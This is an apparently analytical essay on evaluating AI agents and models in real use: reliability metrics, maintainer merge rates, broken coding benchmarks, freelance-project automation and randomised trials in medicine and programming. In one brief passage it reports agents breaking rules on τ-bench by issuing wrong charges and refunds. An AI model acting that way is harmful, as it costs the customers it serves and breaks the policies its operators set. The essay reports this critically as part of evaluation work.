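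I would be careful with the contrast because so few of the injected faults reach the agent. Even so, GPT-5.2 lost 38% of its GAIA accuracy in the fault test. The rewordings also aren't always equivalent to the original questions. In one of the paper's examples, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the reworded version is about the population of Paris.

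On safety, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its τ-bench runs and Claude 3 Haiku in 64%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

### Are larger models less consistent?

Smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency. The paper's explanation is that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. But part of the pattern comes from how consistency is scored, because an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent, which raises the scores of weak models. With 12.9% accuracy on GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku could not score below 0.55 for outcome consistency even if its successes were spread evenly across tasks. GPT-5.5, with 62.8% accuracy, could score as low as 0.07. If each score is rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible value at that model's accuracy, Haiku's lead shrinks from 0.84 versus 0.60 to 0.64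 versus 0.57.

τ-bench happens to offer a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 succeeded on exactly as many runs as Haiku failed, 62 of 78, so the two have the same lowest possible score. The published scores imply that all runs agreed on 21 of 26 tasks for GPT-5.5 and 19 for Haiku. The newer model is slightly more consistent, by a margin that could easily be chance.

Differences in temperature also make the models harder to compare. The group set temperature to zero for ordinary models, but suppliers don't let users set it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models ran at their default settings, probably with more randomness. Some of the newer models' inconsistency may come from this rather than from their size.

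### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks rose from 16.7% to 71.1%, while reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.84. Reliability had less room to improve because it started much closer to its maximum. Measured by distance from a perfect score, inaccuracy fell by 65% and unreliability by 48%, so reliability still lagged, but by much less than in the raw scores.

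The ceiling is most obvious in robustness, which makes up a third of the score. Haiku already scored 0.92, and GPT-5.5 scores 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances cover only some of what happens in real use, and they call for benchmarks that generate harsher changes, such as a migrated database or a new version of a tool.

More importantly, the average hides that nearly all of the gain from Haiku to GPT-5.5 comes from predictability, which rose from 0.43 to 0.82, while consistency averages 0.72 for both models. The measures were designed so that better accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them, but the Brier score doesn't meet that aim. An agent that claims 100% confidence on every task gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. One that claimed 79.5% confidence on every τ-bench task, and was right 79.5% of the time, would get 0.84, the same as GPT-5.5. The claim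 of a lag is therefore weak for the overall score but rather strong for consistency.

In the four months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. The tracker's reliability score rose from 0.72 to 0.79, mostly because GPT-5.5 recovered better from injected faults. The tracker's summary nevertheless says GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. It may be comparing GPT-5.5 with the reasoning version of GPT-5.2.

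A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews, objected to the equal weights, since a bank cares far more about harm than about steady running costs. The reviewer also asked whether using correlated measures counts the same quality twice, and doubted the use of one AI model to judge another and of self-reported confidence, which can shift with the wording of the question. The authors reply that users can choose their own weights, and that most customers can get only self-reported confidence because suppliers don't expose the model's internal probabilities. They list the model grader as a limitation.

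Errors in the tasks can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. In the preprint's results, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.68 for calibration on all 50 airline tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 0.81 on the 26 sound tasks. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve on the sound tasks across agents, so wrong answer keys probably don't explain the lack of progress in consistency.

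Two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold, are a narrow base, as the authors acknowledge. They plan to add scaffolds that people actually use, such as Claude Code. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, the maintainers of the original τ-bench now mark it as outdated, and a successor from March 2026 has corrected tasks.

The broadest objection is that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect agent is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect. In their blog post, they estimate that the pattern of failures matters in high-stakes, unsupervised work until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. They also concede there that a straight line through the preprint's data would reach full reliability in three years. They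 don't believe progress will follow that line, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. That seems right to me, though the data can't confirm this prediction.

### Other tests and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Princeton experiment independently. The closest work is a June working paper, *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the Princeton measures and adds statistical tests for whether an agent's outputs and steps really change when the task is reworded or altered. It uses three other benchmarks, which cover software repair, data transformation and calls to software functions. It also finds that highly accurate agents can be severely inconsistent. But its agents handled rewording well and did badly when the structure of the task changed, the reverse of the Princeton pattern.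 Its structural changes were harsher than Princeton's, such as moving the problem description into a separate issue-tracking tool or adding decoy functions. This suggests that Princeton's high scores for altered formats are largely due to the mildness of its alterations. The working paper does not test whether reliability lags behind accuracy over time.

In late November 2026 the tracker's newest model was still Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, and the group had not tested Claude Opus 4.8. Toloka, which sells AI evaluation, published a later comparison in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*. Two GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on most public agent tests, but every matched GPT-5.6 version scored lower than GPT-5.5 on 711 of Toloka's private office workflows. On tasks where GPT-5.5 reliably succeeded and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures were wrong values or unneeded extra actions,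 such as duplicate records. An agent that goes from always right to always wrong scores 1 on outcome consistency both times, so that metric would not detect this change.

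## Experiments in which professionals judge the finished work

Software can check the airline bookings in τ-bench, but a floor plan, an advertisement or a piece of code has no single right version. An automatic test checks only what its author thought of, so the person who has to use the work may still reject it after it passes. Several experiments since late 2025 have therefore measured whether people with the relevant skills would accept the work, either by asking them or by using written criteria for what they would require.

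### Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

In open-source software, contributors submit code changes, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge them. SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard coding benchmark, takes 500 old problems from such projects and uses automatic tests to judge the solutions. In March 2026, METR reported an experiment in which maintainers judged solutions to these problems.

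Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's sample sizes imply that 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failed changes to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that as the most any contributor could expect from these reviewers, so it divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Merge rates were on average 35 percentage points below test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of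 problems and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

The 68% figure is based on 47 changes, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. It would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written by the project's standards. Newer models tended to fail in less serious ways. The maintainers accepted barely more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's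 models.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after getting comments, as probably happened with the 47 human changes. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores from model to model, but that result mostly disappears when METR leaves out GPT-5.

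### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests also sometimes reject valid changes. METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid change on only one problem. Because the sample is so small, the true share of such problems could be as high as 19%.

OpenAI has audited coding benchmarks on a larger scale. It gave up on SWE-bench Verified because of design faults and contamination (some of the problems had appeared in models' training data), and recommended a successor called SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then examined the successor's 731 public tasks. Software flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its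 recommendation.

Some of the broken tasks have tests that require a detail the instructions never mention, so a correct solution fails. In others, the instructions leave out a requirement or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Still others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI says much of this arises because the original programmers wrote their tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, rather than to define every acceptable solution.

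The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed a fair number of broken ones. Tests that check too little could explain many of those passes. But a model can pass an overly strict test only by guessing a detail the task leaves out or remembering the original code.

### A benchmark that imitates a maintainer

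Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to reduce both kinds of error. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided their grading criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser criteria such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Cognition also tested the grading by trying to get a bad solution through and by checking that an unusual but valid one would pass.

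One task asks for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. Users see the same text either way. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place, so the maintainer marked this as a blocker.

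Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks than the previous version and 43% more blockers per task. Many of its criteria cover requirements that a good programmer would infer, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs and not only where the user noticed it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on this one, while the open model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, widening the gap between them from about 10 points to 28. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

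The 49.1% is an average score, not a merge rate. The share of solutions that clear every blocker must be at least that high, since a solution can clear them all and still lose points for style. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria but don't read the models' answers. Tests, scripts and a second model grade the answers against those criteria, so the benchmark predicts what a maintainer would decide.

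The standard is also higher than what projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle cases that the merged code had missed. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. Human contributors would probably also score well below 100% on FrontierCode.

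### Freelance projects judged as a client would judge them

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) applies the same idea outside programming. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional around 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

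*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best automation rate of 2.5% at launch in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Press reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give 16.1% for the same model. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, explains that this figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 successes, and 15.8% on all 240 is 38. The Center for AI Safety evidently finished the remaining 22 projects, on which Fable 5 succeeded three times, and updated its post.

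Newer models have since overtaken it. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) relays results that Anthropic published in November, in which Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Anthropic sells the leading model, but each result corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240, so the results appear to cover the full set.

| Agent or model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
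| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Work that looks finished can be far from acceptable. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this.

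The Center for AI Safety also built a model grader, an agent that opens both deliverables and judges them as a client would. After calibration on older models, it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a team could still use it to choose between two of them, but not to estimate how much of the work a client would accept.

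On METR's tasks, success falls as the time a human would need goes up, but on the RLI's tasks it doesn't, at least for the models tested up to July. Agents fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, yet finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. So a company can't simply give agents its short jobs and keep the long ones.

### Will better models close the gap?

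The shortfall has two plausible explanations. The models may already be able to do much more of this work if the product around them provides what a human contributor gets: the house rules, suitable tools and somebody who sends back a poor draft. Or the models themselves may lack some ability that newer models are quickly gaining.

METR's caveat and part of the RLI's method both support the first explanation. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a critic, a second agent that inspects each deliverable and returns it for revision until it passes or the budget runs out. The Center says this improved results but doesn't say by how much.

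Some evidence also comes from code that people did merge. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they merged changes that would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. If AI tools explain the rise, models that do poorly alone can contribute a lot of acceptable code when engineers direct and correct them. But the evidence is thin, because models estimated the hours, Epoch calls the result an upper bound on the time saved, and the earlier figure comes from only 101 working days.

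The case for better models rests mainly on how fast the RLI results have risen. The best agent went from 6 acceptable projects to 99 in just over a year, doubling about every three months. Scaffolds and budgets also improved over that period, so better models don't explain the whole rise. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same scaffold with the same tools, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was $150 per project, against $50 for Opus 4.8, mostly because it costs more per token, and that may account for a little of the difference. FrontierCode also supports the case for better models. Its agents receive each project's written rules on tests, formatting and style, and they still fail on things the rules don't cover. Writing more rules would help with the cases somebody has foreseen, but in other cases the model has to work out what the maintainer would want.

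But the pace of improvement depends heavily on the kind of work. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the automation rate on the RLI almost doubled, while the FrontierCode score rose only from 45.5% to 49.1%. Both benchmarks also provide a clear task and the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even very high RLI scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the RLI's projects are so self-contained.

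Epoch has tested models on its own staff's work, which is less tidy. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and the models have to find the relevant background themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a scoring guide based on what Epoch expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

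None of these experiments gave one model the same tasks with and without a professional's comments, which would be the most direct way to separate the two explanations. On present evidence, better models probably explain most of the recent gains on self-contained projects with a clear brief. Where the work depends on unwritten knowledge, a stronger model can't infer all of it, and supplying it is partly an engineering job. Even with Fable 5.2, a client would refuse 141 of the 240 projects. A business selling this work would need someone who could identify those projects before the client did. The one model grader tested for this passed two to three times as many projects as people did.

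## Randomised trials with real users

In the experiments on freelance projects and code changes, the model worked alone and people judged the result. Most users instead ask a model a question, read the answer and decide what to do. To find out whether this helps them, researchers need to compare them with people who don't have the tool. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a large difference in results probably comes from the tool.

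### Medical advice for the public

Language models do well on medical licensing exams. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether the models also help people decide if they should see a doctor, in a study of 1,298 adults in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. Participants read up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions they had considered. The trial randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command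 R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, which had no model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that model users had, which implies a rate under half. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for participants, with no significant difference between those who had a model and those who didn't.

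The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is probably somewhat exaggerated. An answer needed only one correct condition to score, so a model asked to name every relevant condition could score higher by listing many, whereas people named only 1.33 conditions on average. But this can't explain why the control group did better, because its members answered under the same rules as the people with a model.

### Where the information was lost

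Bean and colleagues found that a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. The models' success rate was therefore about a quarter lower with users than without them, and users then missed the relevant condition in about half of the conversations where one came up.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One user given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors ask about such things because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

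The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a single term in the user's message that had little to do with the problem, in one case "Saudi Arabia". Another gave a user part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency number.

Even when a model mentioned the right condition, the user still had to recognise it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and about 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

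In the most alarming case, two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That detail matters medically and partly justifies the different advice, but the first user had no way of knowing that leaving it out could change the answer. A safer product would have asked how the headache started.

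Users didn't necessarily notice that the help had failed. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, although they had done no better. The published results also exclude 98 participants, whom the researchers replaced because the connection to the model timed out before it replied. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of medical advice, but in a real product the same failure would leave a sick person without an answer.

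### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. A model's score on a condition had almost no relationship to the success rate of people using that model. In several cases the model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

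An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, and MedQA offers a list of possible answers. The model doesn't have to find out what the patient left out or persuade anyone to act. The lack of any relationship is less certain than the difference in scores, because some conditions had very few questions (six for tinnitus, for example), so their exam scores were rough estimates.

Developers often use a second model to play the user, which is cheaper than recruiting people. The researchers also tried this, using GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

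The simulation was a weak guide even to which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing what to do, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the data showed no relationship, although ten scenarios per model are too few to rule out a modest one. The simulated patient had the whole scenario in front of it and was good at summarising text, so it rarely left out the details that real people did. The airline tasks in τ-bench also use a simulated customer, so they are a doubtful guide to how an agent would cope with customers who leave things out.

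### Would newer models do better?

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were well behind the best available by the time the paper came out. None of the three was a reasoning model. There appears to be no published repeat of the trial with newer models and real users. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested several later models, but without users. It found most of them unreliable outside emergencies. Only o4-mini and o4-mini-high did better than laypeople, but they recognised only half the cases where self-care was enough.

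Newer models may well ask better questions, which would help with the first loss. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether users would benefit. A repeat of the trial would also need to test the surrounding product. Participants used the study's own chat window, and a product that gave every user a short medical interview might recover much of the missing information even with an old model. The participants were also pretending to be ill. Someone who was really in pain would know where it hurt without reading a description, though fear might make them describe it worse.

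### AI Consult at Penda Health

Trained clinicians should be better than the public at describing a case to an AI model and judging its reply. Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, gives its clinicians a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, non-physicians who can diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma.

The first version, introduced in February 2024, was a button in the electronic medical record. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Since January 2025, the tool has run in the background. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red rating with reasons. A red rating opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but can disregard.

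*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of Penda and OpenAI, argues that the "model-implementation gap" has replaced model quality as the main bottleneck in medical AI. This is the gap between what a model can do and what people manage to do with it in practice.

Penda solved three problems with its tool without changing the model. It first considered calling the model when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In testing, when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the tool called the model again and could show another alert while the clinician was still typing. After launch, so many clinicians used the tool at once that replies became slow, and engineers had to rewrite the code. Penda also prioritised fast replies over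 the better answers a slower reasoning model might give, because advice is useless once the patient has left the room.

### What the 2025 rollout achieved

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version of AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

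Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that such high error rates, and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the benefit. This matters most for the absolute numbers, such as the claim that Penda could avoid 29,000 treatment errors a year, because a clinic with fewer errors would have fewer to prevent.

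The ratings were also rather subjective. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance. They saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study and selected the doctors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered the calls.

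For product builders, the most useful part of the study is the change between February and March. In February, clinicians had been trained to use the tool but got little encouragement beyond that. Penda tracked how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved in both groups, which was possible because the software ran silently for clinicians without the tool. The rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were often missing or ignoring them.

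In March Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected staff at each clinic coached the others, managers discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and clinicians learned how their rate compared with their peers'. The share of visits left with a red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in most kinds of error also grew.

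| Type of error | Reduction in February | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Coaching probably helped, but the whole change can't be attributed to it. Penda was still speeding up the tool and adjusting its alerts in February, and clinicians would have needed time to get used to it. The February figures are also imprecise. The change in treatment errors that month could have been anything from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction, which overlaps with the range for the later period, a reduction of 7% to 18%.

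A correct answer from the model doesn't always help the patient, as a case from February shows. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult issued several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen, but at that stage the software didn't reliably display red alerts. The infant died, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### Good advice ignored, bad advice followed

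A second study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Health*, March 2026), looked more closely at the advice itself, as given by the older version with the button. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for advice.

The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, and only 3.4% of responses contained invented or inaccurate information. Some of those errors came from local abbreviations, such as "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition" and the model read as female genital circumcision. Yet clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits. In 362 visits, about a quarter of the total, they continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the model.

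The reviewers judged 115 responses (7.8%) to contain potentially harmful recommendations. In 67 of those cases (58%), at least part of the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. By contrast, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

Part of this may have a less worrying explanation. A later audit of the 37 most serious cases found that most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "follows" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice means changing the plan. If many of the other 78 harmful responses were similar, the difference between 58% and 22% mostly reflects how reluctant clinicians were to change their minds. That is still dangerous, because the tool's approval could make them more confident in a mistake. Follow-up reviews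 found no patients harmed by the advice. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether patients were better off with the tool.

### The trial that followed patients

That was the aim of the third study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). It randomised 103 clinical officers, of whom 52 had the background version of AI Consult. This was a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises groups instead of individuals, and each officer's patients formed a group. Randomising patients separately would have meant switching the tool on and off for each clinician, who might have applied what they learned from it to patients seen without it.

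The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether each reported event counted.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group, so the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore consistent with anything from a large benefit to slight harm.

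The result probably reversed because the two groups had very different shares of patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where more patients had the tool, the tool looks worse than it is.

Suppose there are only two clinics, and the tool reduces failures by a quarter at both, from 4% to 3% at the first and from 1% to 0.75% at the second. If 70% of the AI group but only 30% of the control group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is 2.3% with the tool and 1.9% without it. The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful in the totals. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem. Differences between officers may have contributed in the same way. Without failure rates for each clinic and officer, we can't tell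 how much either kind of difference mattered.

The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it doesn't show that patients benefited. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that clinicians could ignore. If AI Consult prevents a quarter of failures, a trial of this size would probably be too small to detect it. Their best estimate is that the tool prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more.

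### Better notes and disregarded alerts

The clearest improvement was in the written record. Independent doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Prescribing changed little, and so did the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the model's 4-cent cost, which excludes building and running the rest of the tool.

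The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about the advice was justified in only 28% of cases. This makes it hard to blame the model alone for the disappointing result, but it doesn't prove that following all the advice would have cured more patients. One of the trial's authors points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does.

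The difference from the 2025 rollout is therefore smaller than it looks. Both studies found better records but no clear benefit for patients. The trial also offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, so it can't show what AI Consult would achieve with the coaching Penda used in March. Its control group wasn't new to AI, because clinicians across the network could use the button version in 2024 and the rollout ended only four days before the trial began. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool gradually made fewer mistakes even before it gave them any advice in a visit. If some of those clinicians were in the trial's control group, the trial would have underestimated the tool's benefit.

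### METR's trials with experienced programmers

All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered Penda's survey said the tool improved the care they gave. METR's research on programmers is a good reason not to rely on such answers.

In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer. According to METR (2026), the developers overestimated the speedup from AI by an average of 40 percentage points, which means they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

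METR (2025) worried that people would read the result as evidence that AI tools were generally useless. The result applied to experienced people working on particular projects with early 2025 tools. The tasks weren't quite typical either. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and large, open-ended ones because they were hard to define for the study.

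That problem became much worse in the follow-up, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

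The results suggest a benefit, but neither follow-up estimate rules out a slowdown. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

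Leaving tasks out of a trial can greatly change the average saving it measures. If tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves about 17% overall. If developers keep that third out of the study, the trial will show no saving.

A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others started an agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so they didn't know how much time to record.

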